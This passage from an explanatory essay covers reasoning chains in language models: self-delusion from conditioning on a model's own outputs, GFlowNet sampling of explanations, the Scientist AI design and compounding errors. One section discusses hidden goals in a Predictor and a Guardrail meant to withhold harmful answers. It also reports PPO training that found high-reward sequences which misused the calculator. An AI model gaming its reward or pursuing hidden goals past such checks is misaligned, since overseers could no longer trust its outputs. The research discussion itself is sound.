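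The harm grows with how much a step reveals about the framing. If a model stated its framing outright and treated the statement as a fact about the person, it would assign A a probability of 1 or 0, and no later evidence could change that. Its average probability for A over chains would stay at 0.7, the same as if it had never found the post.

### Treating one's own output as an intervention

Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion and trace it to a confounder, a hidden factor that influenced both the text the model learned from and the later evidence. In the ladder example, the confounder is whether the person has manners or law in mind.

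In the game of two boxes, their remedy was to treat the model's own choice as an intervention, a term from the theory of causation. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain it with a lawn sprinkler whose use depends on the season. A farmer who notices that the sprinkler has been on for ten minutes learns something about the season, and therefore about how much rain to expect. A farmer who switches it on for ten minutes learns nothing about the season, but can still predict how slippery the pavement will be. The second case is an intervention, and the usual notation for it is do(...). For the ladder, the two ways of updating are

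P(A | r, o) is proportional to P(A) × P(r | A) × P(o | A, r);

P(A | do(r), o) is proportional to P(A) × P(o | A, r).

The second line differs only in dropping the factor P(r | A). In the example, that factor is 0.6 for manners and 0.2 for law, so a model that keeps it triples the odds on manners each time it makes such a remark. Without the factor, every chain arrives at 0.538.

Ortega and colleagues show the consequences over repeated choices with five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The model imitates an expert who knows the best machine and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. In two of the three runs in which the model conditioned on its own choices, it settled on a wrong machine. In one of those, it played that machine 19 times out of 20 and won only 5 times. In all three runs that treated its choices as interventions, it ended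 up mostly on the best machine. Six runs are only an illustration, but the pattern follows from the probabilities. If the model counts its own choice as evidence, choosing a machine multiplies the odds that it is the best, relative to any other, by 0.6/0.1, or 6. A loss multiplies them by 0.25/0.75, or one third, so the odds double each time the model plays a machine and loses.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from language. A model that is uncertain who wrote a research paper guesses "Maxwell". That guess is then part of its input, and the model may treat it as information and build on it. The exact result covers this chain as long as no outside evidence arrives. If "Maxwell" had a probability of 5%, then 5% of chains should contain the name and stay consistent with it. Someone reading one of those chains would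 be wrong to take the sampled name as the model's belief about who wrote the paper. Self-delusion starts when the model opens the paper, sees a smudged or abbreviated name, and treats it as evidence for Maxwell because of its earlier guess.

Dropping the factor for every purpose would also be wrong, because the remark is still evidence about the framing of the text, though not about what the person meant. Ortega and colleagues make a related point about their boxes. If someone filled the boxes in response to the choice, the choice would be informative about the contents, even as an intervention. The right rule depends on what causes what, which probabilities learned from text do not determine.

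Training a model to make the distinction is difficult. A standard language model handles all tokens the same way, whoever wrote them, and Ortega and colleagues argue that a token and its intervened version are best seen as entirely different symbols. In their training method, the model chooses an action, an expert says what they would have done in that situation, and the model is scored on the probability it gave to the expert's action. The expert must be available to answer, because recordings of past experts are generally not enough. Once the model chooses differently from the recorded expert, the rest of the recording no longer applies.

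Douglas and colleagues propose retraining the model on records of its own actions and their real consequences. In one of their examples, a model imitates a stock trader who has private information. The trader's purchases always make money, so at first the model predicts a profit from anything it buys. In its own records, it loses about half the time, and by training on them it learns that its purchases are not evidence that the price will rise. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining removes the delusion in the limit. They also suggest that the fine-tuning that turns a language model into an assistant often has this effect, though their tests used small models on simple games. Ortega and colleagues warn that a model that learns from its own text will only confirm its delusions. The two claims are compatible because the retraining that Douglas and colleagues propose also uses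 the real consequences of the model's actions.

### Steps that do no harm, and steps drawn again

Many steps in a chain need no such correction. If a step follows from the question by calculation, such as "17 times 23 is 391", a correct reasoner would write it with the same probability whatever the person meant and whatever the hidden facts are. The factor for that step is equal under every hypothesis and cancels out, so conditioning and intervening give the same posterior. The same is true of random choices that don't depend on the hidden facts, such as which prime number to try first. As Ortega and colleagues note, self-delusion requires a hidden confounder, and it stays small when the outside evidence is informative enough to settle the matter by itself. Suppose the post about the price of a ladder were twenty times as probable under law as under manners, instead of twice. The probability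 of A would then be 0.26 in one chain and 0.06 in the other, instead of 0.78 and 0.37, and the correct value would be 0.10.

A program can also repair the error without changing the model, by discarding the sampled steps once the evidence arrives and drawing them again. In the ladder example, it would add the post to the question and start over. The new chain would draw the manners framing with probability 0.538 and write its remarks to match, and the chain rule would hold exactly with x and o together replacing the question. Ortega and colleagues show that their rule for interventions amounts to this kind of redrawing. After each observation, the model draws a new hypothesis from the posterior based on observations alone and acts as an expert would if that hypothesis were true, a procedure known as Thompson sampling.

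Redrawing takes a lot of computation when a chain consults a search engine every few steps, since all the earlier reasoning has to be redrawn after each result. When several chains are available, it takes less computation to keep them and weight each by the probability of the evidence given that chain. In the example, chains with the remark get a weight of about 0.34 and chains without it about 0.44, and the weighted average for A is again 0.538.

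Both methods must account for what the model did to obtain the evidence. If its remark about manners led it to search for advice on apologies, the search will return pages about apologies whatever the person had in mind. The query must therefore stay in the factor P(o | A, r), even after the program discards the reasoning that led to it.

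## Why limited predictors reason in steps, and how they can be trained to sample explanations

By the averaging identity, a predictor that could already compute P(y | x) exactly would gain nothing on average from writing a chain. A single chain would only add noise to a correct probability. On a mathematical question, it would not even add noise, because an ideal reasoner with unlimited computation gives "391 is prime" a probability of zero before it writes anything, and no correct step can change that. If a language model starts at 40% and drops to zero after writing "17 times 23 is 391", the step helped because the model's first estimate was poor.

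So chains improve only inexact predictors. A model may be inexact because it has had too little computation, as with 391. Bengio and colleagues give a larger example in their 2026 paper on Scientist AI: a good proof sketch may justify more confidence in a conjecture than a network's direct estimate from the axioms does. A model may also be inexact because the relevant facts never appeared together in its training data. This second cause is easier to study, since researchers can control a small model's training data.

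### When steps bring an estimate closer to the truth

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, illustrate the problem with a question about the climate of France's capital. Encyclopedia pages about countries name the capital, and pages about cities describe the climate, but few pages about countries describe the climate of the capital. A model trained on such pages has good probabilities for each link and poor ones for the two ends. Call the ends A and C and the link B. If A says nothing more about C once B is known, then

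P(C | A) = the sum over all values of B of P(B | A) × P(C | B).

A model can estimate the right-hand side by sampling B, treating it as given, and averaging over several samples.

They prove that reasoning in steps helps in a simple case. The variables form a line in which each depends only on the one before it, and the training data contain only pairs of neighbours. The learner minimises the usual prediction loss plus a penalty that pulls every prediction towards the uniform distribution. Its estimates for neighbours are therefore a mixture of the true probability and the uniform one. It has no data on variables further apart, so its direct estimates for them are uniform. Sampling the variables in between and averaging over their values gives a less biased estimate.

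Suppose each variable is "yes" or "no" and matches its neighbour 95% of the time, and the penalty gives the uniform distribution a fifth of the weight. The learner then puts the probability that two neighbours match at 0.86. Its estimates for more distant pairs are:

| Links between the two variables | True probability of a match | Estimate through the steps | Direct estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.905 | 0.759 | 0.5 |
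| 4 | 0.828 | 0.634 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.674 | 0.519 | 0.5 |

The steps always help, but each link adds some of the learner's error, and after ten links the estimate is barely better than chance.

To test whether real language models behave this way, Prystawski and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on data from artificial Bayesian networks, which are sets of variables with arrows showing which ones directly influence which. Each network had 100 yes-or-no variables and 100 random arrows, and they kept ten networks in which some distant variables were strongly related. Each training sample listed only the values of a central variable and those within a few arrows of it, with each variable left out 20% of the time. In every network, 25 strongly related pairs never appeared together in a sample.

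They then asked each model for the probability of one member of such a pair given the other. The model either answered directly, first filled in an ideal list of the variables that lie between the two, or generated its own choice of variables and values until it reached the one in question. For the two methods with steps, they averaged the final probability over ten chains. Both methods came significantly closer to the true probabilities than direct answers did, a difference they call the reasoning gap. The models did about as well when they chose the variables themselves as when they were given the ideal list.

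The gap depended on how the training data were arranged:

- Models that saw nearly all the variables in every sample did about as well with direct answers as with chains.
- When the neighbourhoods came from a different network, so that the variables in a sample had little to do with each other, chains no longer gave accurate answers. The models had not learned reliable probabilities even for pairs they had seen together, with a mean squared error above 0.05, compared with 0.004 or less for correct neighbourhoods.
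- Chains of irrelevant variables did not help in any condition.

For pairs that had appeared together in the correct neighbourhoods, direct answers were almost perfect, so steps were unnecessary.

A model that trained on local data and reasoned in steps also needed less training. It closely matched the true probabilities after about 120 million tokens. A model that answered directly needed more than three times as many to do as well, even though its training data covered all the variables, including the pairs in question.

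In these experiments, a model that conditioned on values it had just made up got closer to the truth than one that did not. The steps replaced part of the bias with variance, which averaging reduces, so the error was high with only a few chains and fell quickly as the number of chains grew. Every training sample was true, so the artificial worlds leave out the false beliefs found in ordinary text.

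### Training a model to sample explanations

Prystawski and colleagues' models learned useful steps from the training data alone. For harder questions, a model may rarely write the chains that lead to the right answer, and it needs further training to find them. In *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) treat this as inferring a latent variable. Given a question x and its correct answer y, they want the model to sample chains z from the posterior P(z | x, y), so that each chain appears as often as it would among the chains that end in y.

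In the ladder example, the joint probability of the manners framing and "yes" is 0.63, and the joint probability of the law framing and "yes" is 0.06. If the answer is known to be "yes", the posterior probability of manners is 0.63 / 0.69, or about 91%. With real chains, the language model can compute the joint probability of any particular chain and answer, but there are too many chains to add up the total this division needs. The model also can't sample from the posterior simply by writing the chain from left to right, because the right probability for the first word depends on how likely its continuations are to lead to the answer.

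Their solution is to fine-tune the model with a generative flow network, or GFlowNet. Each chain receives a reward R(z), here the joint probability of that chain and the answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the model to produce the chains with the highest reward, so in the ladder example the model would learn to write only the manners framing. A GFlowNet learns to write each chain with a probability proportional to its reward, so it would write the manners framing 91% of the time and the law framing 9%.

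The training loss shows why this works. Write q for the probabilities of the model in training, and let it choose after every token whether to stop. For each point i in a chain, define

F(i) = R(z1, ..., zi) / q(stop | z1, ..., zi),

where the numerator is the reward the chain would get if it ended there. For every pair of points i and j, with i before j, the loss is the square of

log [ F(i) × q(zi+1 | z1, ..., zi) × ... × q(zj | z1, ..., zj−1) / F(j) ].

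The loss is zero only if the fraction equals 1 for every pair in every chain. Taking i = 0, the point before the first token, and rearranging gives

q(z1) × q(z2 | z1) × ... × q(zj | z1, ..., zj−1) × q(stop | z1, ..., zj) = R(z1, ..., zj) / F(0).

The left-hand side is the probability that the model writes exactly this chain and then stops. F(0) is the same for every chain, so this probability is proportional to the chain's reward. If the model always stops eventually, the probabilities add up to 1, so F(0) equals the sum of all the rewards, which is 0.69 in the ladder example. At zero loss, the model samples exactly from the posterior, and F(0) gives the answer's probability, which nobody could compute by adding up chains.

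A large enough model could reach zero loss on all chains at once, so the training chains do not have to be sampled with the model's current probabilities. Hu and colleagues mix fresh chains with stored ones and with chains sampled at a different temperature, which helps the model find good explanations it would rarely write. In practice, the loss never reaches zero, and the remaining error affects every step the model samples.

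The first test of the method used a task with a known target, the uniform distribution. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, was asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, and it produced some numbers much more often than others. Training with PPO, a form of reinforcement learning, taught it to give valid numbers but didn't even out their frequencies, because every valid number earned the same reward. GFlowNet training made the numbers almost uniform. The KL divergence between the model's distribution and the target, which is zero when the two match, fell from 3.37 to about 0.0001.

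In two other tasks, the same model had to write a chain before answering. In the first, it classified sentences from film reviews as objective or subjective, writing a short rationale as the chain, and a vote over ten chains decided the answer. In the second, it solved addition and subtraction problems with a calculator that handles only two numbers at a time. The model trained on expressions with three or four numbers, and was then tested on expressions with five to see whether it could handle longer ones. Supervised fine-tuning, the usual alternative, trains a model to reproduce given examples.

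| Task | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO | GFlowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 10 labelled examples | 64.3% | – | 71.4% |
| Reviews, 20 examples | 69.1% | – | 81.1% |
| Reviews, 50 examples | 89.7% | – | 87.7% |
| Arithmetic, 3 numbers | 72.1% | 30.6% | 95.2% |
| Arithmetic, 4 numbers | 19.6% | 13.7% | 75.4% |
| Arithmetic, 5 numbers | 12.8% | 5.6% | 40.7% |

The advantage on reviews disappeared with 50 examples, but on arithmetic it was large throughout. PPO did badly on arithmetic partly because the language model that computed the reward could not distinguish good chains from bad ones. PPO found sequences with high rewards that did not even use the calculator correctly. The GFlowNet was less exposed to errors in the reward because it spread its samples over all chains with a substantial reward.

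These accuracies show that the training was useful, but unlike the test with random numbers, they do not measure how close the samples came to the posterior. That posterior, Q(z | x, y), is the language model's own and may be wrong. Hu and colleagues say that their method improves inference without improving the model's knowledge, so it does not address miscalibration. Their models have at most 6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

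### With the answer and without it

Chains sampled given both the question and the answer follow a different distribution from chains sampled given the question alone. In the ladder example, the manners framing should appear in 91% of chains if the answer is known to be "yes", in 23% if it is known to be "no", and in 70% if only the question is known. The last figure is the average of the first two, weighted by the probabilities of "yes" and "no": 0.69 × 0.913 + 0.31 × 0.226 = 0.7.

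The danger is using the first figure in place of the third. If a model learned to explain "yes" and then reasoned the same way about the open question, it would start 91% of its chains from the manners framing. It would answer "yes" about 84% of the time instead of 69%, because it would treat a "yes" that nobody had yet given as evidence for that framing.

Hu and colleagues' sampler reads both the beginning and the ending of a story when filling in a missing sentence, because the ending is available in use as well as in training. For arithmetic and reviews, it reads only the question, and they train it to match the posterior over chains given the correct answer. It therefore has to learn to predict from the question alone which chains would be probable if that answer were known. This makes sense when every question has one correct answer, because the training is meant to favour chains that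 produce correct answers.

In forecasting, similar questions may have the answer "yes" on some occasions and "no" on others, and the two answers call for different posteriors over explanations. A sampler that is given only the question cannot match both, so its loss cannot reach zero. To keep its forecasts calibrated, it has to draw explanations from P(z | x), the distribution given the question but not the outcome.

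### How Scientist AI reasons within a query

Scientist AI, proposed by Bengio and colleagues in 2025, applies the idea of latent explanations to statements about the world. It has a world model, which generates theories, and an inference machine, which answers questions. Each theory's weight is its prior probability times the probability it gives to the observed data. The prior falls exponentially with the theory's length. The answer to a question is the weighted average of the theories' predictions. Nobody can list all the theories, so a neural network has to approximate this average. Bengio and colleagues name GFlowNets as one way to train the network, but note that researchers had so far used them only for short theories in narrow domains.

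The 2026 paper is more specific about what the reasoning is made of. It requires *epistemic contextualisation*, which means marking every record in the training data as either a *factual observation* or a *communication act*. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that has been run, or a proven statement. A communication act records that someone said or wrote something, along with the source, place and time. When in doubt, the system records a communication act. For example, it would record that the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. Whether the Earth does accelerate upwards is a separate, unobserved variable, and the predictor has to estimate its probability from all the data.

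Contextualisation is meant to separate what people often write from what is true. A thousand records of people writing that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck would count as facts about those people. For any record of someone claiming x, Bengio and colleagues require the possible explanations considered in training to include "x is true". They expect the predictor to favour true claims over time, because one fact about the world can explain many people's statements, measurements and translations. They present this as an assumption to test. They set requirements for contextualisation but give no algorithm for it, and they say the predictor would not start from an existing language model.

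When a question needs more than a quick estimate, the system reasons with two components. The *Explainer*, which is trained to find relevant considerations, proposes a few statements and may arrange them in a chain. The *Predictor* estimates the probability that each is true. The system samples a truth value for each statement from those probabilities, uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of the answer given these values, and averages the estimates over several sets of samples. For the ladder, the Explainer might propose "The person has manners in mind". The Predictor would give this statement a probability of 0.7. It would then give the answer a probability of 0.9 in samples where the statement is true and 0.2 where it is false, so the average would approach 0.69.

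When an ordinary language model writes "This is really a question about manners", it raises the possibility and accepts it at the same time. In the Scientist AI design, a statement can come up and then turn out false. The chain also consists of claims that are either true or false, so it does not continue any person's text, whereas an ordinary chain may start imitating a particular author. How far this would protect a working system is unknown, since it depends on the Predictor's probabilities and on contextualisation working as intended.

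The Predictor keeps no memory between queries, so a badly chosen set of truth values affects only one query unless a program outside the Predictor passes it on to later ones.

### Choosing an explanation instead of sampling one

A system that generates several explanations and keeps only the one that leaves the answer most certain can report the wrong probability. In the ladder question, one framing puts the answer at 0.9 and the other at 0.2. This rule would always pick the manners framing, because 0.9 is closer to certainty, and would always report 0.9, although the correct probability is 0.69.

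More chains make the error worse. If a program samples two chains and keeps the more certain one, it keeps a chain about manners unless both are about law. It therefore keeps a manners chain 91% of the time, and the average report is 0.84. With ten chains, the average is almost 0.9.

The effect is most serious for rare framings. Suppose the manners framing had a probability of only 1%, so that the correct probability of "yes" was 0.207. A plain average over 100 chains would usually come close to that. A program that kept the most certain of the 100 would report 0.9 in 63% of runs, because that is how often at least one chain would be about manners. If it considered every framing instead of sampling them, it would report 0.9 every time. Its expected Brier score would then be 0.64, worse than the 0.25 it would get for always answering 0.5. The bias comes from selecting a chain after sampling,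 even though the sampling itself is correct.

The program may choose which *statement* to consider, but not whether it is true. By the averaging identity, an ideal predictor that averages over a statement's two truth values gets 0.69 whichever statement the program raises. The program may therefore pick the statement whose truth value is expected to reduce uncertainty the most, much as a doctor may order the most informative test but may not choose its result. It may also end a chain early once the answer is nearly certain, as long as it also counts the chains that stay uncertain, because dropping those would be another form of selection.

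The published designs mostly avoid this error. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues consider two equally good explanations, only one of which predicts that an action will cause harm. They argue that the system should average the two probabilities of harm, since relying on either explanation alone would be arbitrary and overconfident. In the 2026 design, the Explainer chooses the statements, but the Predictor supplies their truth values and the system averages over the results. Bengio and colleagues call the Explainer "a computational-efficiency device, not an independent source of truth".

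That protection is complete only if the Predictor is coherent. According to the 2026 paper, the Predictor will never exactly represent a consistent probability distribution in practice. If it arrives at a probability of 0.69 for "yes" through one statement and 0.60 through another, the Explainer's choice of statement changes the answer. An Explainer that tends to raise one kind of consideration could then bias the results without ever supplying a truth value. The training objective is meant to penalise such inconsistencies, which Potash found in current language models.

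The design also lets the program surrounding the Predictor choose among candidate outputs that are each internally consistent, provided it follows explicit criteria that people can audit. An audit would reveal a rule that favoured the most certain explanation, but the probabilities would still be biased until someone changed the rule.

### What the 2026 safety argument covers

The 2026 paper's main safety argument concerns hidden goals in the Predictor. Its central requirement is that training must never reward or select a Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. The Predictor may learn to forecast consequences, but training does not favour one consequence over another. A separate check, the Guardrail, withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm by too much.

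Bengio and colleagues then ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous Predictor, one that would cause more than an acceptable increase in the risk of that harm even with the Guardrail in place. They group all possible Predictors into bands with similar training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and let C be the largest factor by which training can raise that share within a band. At every stage of training,

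the probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

The theorem holds because the share of dangerous Predictors in each band is at most C × R, so the average over the bands is too. It is harder to argue that both numbers are small. For R, the paper gives the example of a Guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 critical turns with each of 100 users before the specified harm occurred. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power −20,000. This figure is only illustrative, since the errors of one neural network are unlikely to be independent, and the theorem does not assume that they are. The argument for a small C is that training has no signal that points towards dangerous Predictors. Neither number can be computed directly in practice. Experiments could show that a proposed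 value of R is too low, but could not prove that it is high enough.

Even if the argument succeeds, it leaves out most of the accidents that can happen in a chain, because the paper excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes due to a lack of data or computation. A Predictor with no goals can still sample an unlikely reading of a question and follow it to a bad answer, and averaging over a few samples offers limited protection when the reading is rare. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an instruction has a meaning under which the proposed action would cause harm half the time, and the action is otherwise safe. The correct probability of harm is 0.005. With ten samples, the average is zero about 90% of the time and at least 0.05 otherwise. This estimate is unbiased, but a Guardrail with a threshold of 0.004 would usually let the action through, although the correct probability exceeds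 the threshold.

For a single statement, the system can avoid this noise by evaluating both the true and the false case and weighting them by 0.01 and 0.99. With n statements, there are 2ⁿ combinations, so this soon becomes impractical, and the system has to sample or leave some statements out. Weighting both cases also works only if the Explainer generates the dangerous reading.

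## How small errors at each step add up

A trained model never matches P exactly, whichever of the three standards P represents. It might give a step a probability of 0.7065 when the correct probability is 0.7. One such error hardly matters, but a chain can have thousands of steps, and an error near the start also changes which steps the model writes later.

### The divergence of a whole chain

KL divergence measures how far Q is from P:

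KL(P‖Q) = the mean of log [P(z) / Q(z)] over z drawn from P.

Divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. One model in an earlier example gave the manners framing a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.7, so its divergence is 0.7 × log(0.7/0.95) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.05), or 0.324 nats.

For a whole chain, the chain rule turns P(z) and Q(z) into products with one factor per step, counting the answer as the last step. The logarithm of a ratio of products is a sum of logarithms, so the divergence splits into one term per step:

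For a given input x, the KL divergence between P and Q over a whole chain of reasoning is the sum of the average divergences at each step. Step k contributes the mean of KL(P(zₖ | x, z₁, ..., zₖ₋₁) ‖ Q(zₖ | x, z₁, ..., zₖ₋₁)), where the mean is taken over earlier steps z₁, ..., zₖ₋₁ sampled from P.

The mean in each term is over prefixes drawn from P, where a prefix is everything in the chain before step k. The equation is exact even if errors at different steps depend on each other.

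A figure in nats doesn't tell a user how often the answers will be wrong. The total variation distance is more useful for that. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event, and Pinsker's inequality limits it:

total variation distance ≤ √(KL / 2).

For the model that favours manners, the bound is 0.40 and the true distance is 0.25.

The next table compares two longer chains. Each step is an independent choice between two options. P gives the first option a probability of 0.7, while Q gives it 0.7065 in the shorter chain and 0.72 in the longer one.

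| Steps | Nats per step | Total nats | Pinsker's bound | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 2,000 | 0.001 | 2 | 1 | 0.68 |

A bound of 1 is uninformative because total variation distance never exceeds 1. In the long chain, the true distance is also large, so even a sharper inequality would not give a small bound.

In the short chain, the two distributions overlap almost completely, even though adding up its 200 errors of 0.0065 gives 1.3, which is also an uninformative bound. Those errors raise the expected number of first options in a chain by only 1.3, while that number varies by chance by about 6.5 from one chain to the next. In the long chain, the shift is 40 and the chance variation is about 20.

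### Rare outcomes

An error of up to 0.10 in probability may be tolerable for an answer that should come up 69% of the time, but the same error could make an outcome that should almost never happen occur about 10% of the time.

Suppose an outcome has probability p under P and q under Q. The smallest divergence that allows this is

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

The whole chain reaches this minimum if Q gets the total probability of the outcome wrong but otherwise keeps the same proportions between chains as P.

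| Probability under P | Probability under Q | Smallest divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0007 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 | 0.020 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.105 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.60 |

The 200-step chain, with a total error of 0.02 nats, could therefore produce a 1-in-10,000 outcome in one chain out of 50. At the same error rate per step, a chain of about 1,000 steps could produce it one time in ten. To guarantee that the outcome stays below 1 in 1,000 over 200 steps, the average error must be at most about 3 millionths of a nat per step.

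Training does little to prevent this, because log loss penalises a model much more heavily for missing things people write than for adding things they don't. The loss in pretraining is the average of −log Q over real text, and its excess over the lowest possible value is KL(P‖Q). If each token of a 1,000-token text carries one nat of unavoidable uncertainty, the lowest possible loss is 1,000 nats, and the error that makes a rare outcome a thousand times too common adds 0.01% to it. The opposite mistake, almost ruling out something that happens one time in ten, adds nearly six times as much (last row of the table).

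Errors after the rare outcome also add little to the loss, because the loss is an average over prefixes that P produces. Suppose the outcome is a strange framing, and Q is wrong by 0.1 nats at each of the 500 steps that follow it, or 50 nats in total. P produces the framing once in 10,000 chains, so the average loss per chain rises by only 0.005 nats. But if the model opens one in ten of its own chains with that framing, those chains all go through the 500 badly predicted steps.

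These worst cases require nearly all of the divergence to fall on one outcome, and a small total does not imply that it does. We would need experiments to find out whether real models concentrate their errors this way, for instance on rare characters.

### When a model continues its own errors

Researchers in imitation learning, where a program learns to act from records of an expert, have long worked on the gap between the expert's prefixes and the learner's own. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out that a learner's actions influence the situations it faces next, and derived a bound on its losses that grows with the square of the task's length.

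An example shows why the number of errors grows roughly with the square of the task's length. Suppose a learner errs with probability 0.001 at each step in familiar situations, and errs at every step after its first mistake because the situations are now unfamiliar. It makes about 5 errors on average in a task of 100 steps, and about 19 in a task of 200 steps, since a mistake is about twice as likely and about twice as many steps follow it. Ross and Bagnell proposed training the learner over several rounds of interaction, gradually shifting control from the expert's policy to the learned one, and tested this on two video games.

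Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the quadratic growth is not inevitable, even without interaction. They analysed training with log loss, the same loss that language models use. Their starting point is that the log losses of all the steps add up to the log probability of the whole sequence, so the training fits the distribution of whole sequences. If the class of models contains the true distribution, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

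D² ≤ 2 log(M/δ) / n.

Here M is the number of models in the class, n is the number of training sequences, and D² is the squared Hellinger distance, the sum over all sequences of (√P − √Q)². The length of the sequences does not appear in the bound. With a million models, 10,000 training sequences and δ = 0.01, D² is at most 0.0037. So if someone scores each text between 0 and 1, the model's average score is at most 0.06 below that of real text, whether the texts have 100 tokens or 100,000.

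When the expert never acts at random, the main argument of the proof relies on the learner and the expert being in the same situations until they first disagree. The probability that they ever disagree is therefore the same on the expert's path as on the learner's, and training on the expert's path limits it. The loss is at most this probability times the largest possible loss on the whole task.

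The KL sum still has a term for every step, but the error per step can shrink as the number of steps grows, because a transformer uses the same parameters at every step and longer training texts give more evidence about them. Without shared parameters, M grows exponentially with length, and the bound grows in proportion to length. The guarantee covers sequences as long as those in training, so it does not apply when a model writes much longer chains.

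The effect of length also depends on how the task is scored. If every step can gain or lose a point, a longer task has more points to lose. Foster and colleagues prove that in this case, when the expert acts partly at random, as writers of text do, the number of training sequences needed can still grow with the square of the length. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, they normalised the score, and losses did not grow with length. Small tests on language generation mostly agreed, though the pattern was less clear.

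Even here, the probability of a rare outcome can change by a large factor. A squared distance of 0.0037 limits the change in the average score, but a 1-in-10,000 outcome could still become about 1 in 200.

### When no available model is correct

The assumption that the class contains the true distribution is doubtful for human text, because no network of limited size can reproduce that distribution exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens without this assumption.

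An example shows how log loss can then go wrong. Suppose training has to choose between two models, both imperfect:

- Model A is correct on 99.9% of chains. The rest are of a kind it cannot represent, and it gives each of their tokens a tenth of the correct probability.
- Model B opens the ladder question with the manners framing in 2.4% of chains instead of 70%, and is otherwise correct.

Model B has a divergence of 2.0 nats at any length. Model A's is 0.001 × log 10 nats per token, or 0.23 nats for 100-token chains and 2.3 nats for 1,000-token chains. On the longer chains, training with log loss will therefore select model B, which gets the framing wrong most of the time, however much data there is. A few chains on which a model does very badly can outweigh its accuracy on all the others, and this effect grows with chain length.

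Rohatgi and colleagues measure this by dividing the squared Hellinger distance of the model that training selects by that of the best model in the class. For log loss, they prove that this ratio is at most of the order of H log W / δ, apart from an error that vanishes with more data. H is the number of steps, and W is the largest factor by which any model in the class underestimates the correct probability of a token. They also give cases in which the ratio grows in proportion to H. Even if the best model has a squared distance of only 0.0001, training with log loss may select one whose distance is substantial once chains reach thousands of steps.

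A second lower bound shows that for some problems, the ratio must grow at least in proportion to H for every method that fits one step at a time, whatever the loss and even with unlimited data. But the distances are tiny in the problems used to prove this. The best model's squared distance is 2 to the power −H, which at 20 steps is about one in a million, and 20 times that is still only about 0.00002. The construction also uses separate parameters for every step, whereas a transformer shares parameters across steps. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge the small distances as a caveat and leave a stronger construction as an open problem.

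The training data contain enough information to avoid this growth. A method that compares the probabilities of whole sequences keeps the ratio constant, but it has to search over pairs of competing models, which is impractical for large classes of models. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can come close to a constant ratio even for a simple class, although growth like the square root of H remains possible. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, for a vocabulary of two tokens, fitting blocks of K tokens together reduces the ratio to the order of H/K, but the computation required rises steeply as K grows.

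### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has drawn a much stronger conclusion from compounding errors. If each token has a probability e of leaving the set of correct continuations, and no later token can repair the damage, then the probability that a text of n tokens is correct is

(1 − e)^n.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that this probability halves about every 70 tokens if e is 1%, and about every 700 if e is 0.1%. LeCun concludes that autoregressive language models "are doomed". He repeated this at New York University in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

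The usual reply is that the argument wrongly assumes errors are independent and irreversible. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. Miranda lists a third assumption, that the error probability e is the same at every position.

By the chain rule, the probability of a chain without errors is always (1 − e1) × (1 − e2) × ... × (1 − en), where ek is the probability of an error at step k given no earlier errors. LeCun's formula holds if these probabilities stay constant, but dependence between errors can make them fall. Suppose half of all questions are so easy that the model never errs, while on the other half it errs with probability 0.002 per step. The average is 0.001, for which the formula predicts that 13.5% of chains are correct after 2,000 steps. The true share is 51%,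 and it never drops below half. Here ek falls because the chains still correct after many steps are mostly those on easy questions.

Concentrating the errors at a few forking points, however, helps only if longer chains don't have proportionally more forks. Concentration alone makes no difference, since ten forks with a 2% risk of error each leave 82% of chains correct, the same as a 0.01% risk at each of 2,000 steps.

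LeCun's formula also gives the worst case for the KL sum. If every chain that P produces is correct, the probability that a chain from Q is correct is at least exp(−KL). *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) proves a general form of this bound. For a total of 2 nats, the bound is 13.5%, which matches LeCun's formula with e = 0.001 and 2,000 steps. Q's chains are correct more often than this unless the entire divergence consists of probability lost to incorrect chains.

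The model's ability to recover from errors changes the result most. *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, an online discussion of the argument, includes the reply that a model can write down a wrong answer and then revise it, so the probability of error may rise and later fall. Miranda describes this as a chain with two states, on track and off track. If a model goes off track with probability 0.01 per step and gets back on with probability 0.1, it will be on track about 91% of the time, however long the chain is. With the same error rate, LeCun's formula would leave 0.004% of chains correct after 1,000 steps. The formula requires every token to be right, while the two-state chain only requires the model to be right at the end, which is usually what matters for a reasoning chain.

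How fast errors grow in practice has to be measured. Miranda proposes to test which curve fits the success rates of real models that work with a checker, such as software that verifies each step of a formal proof, but reports no results.

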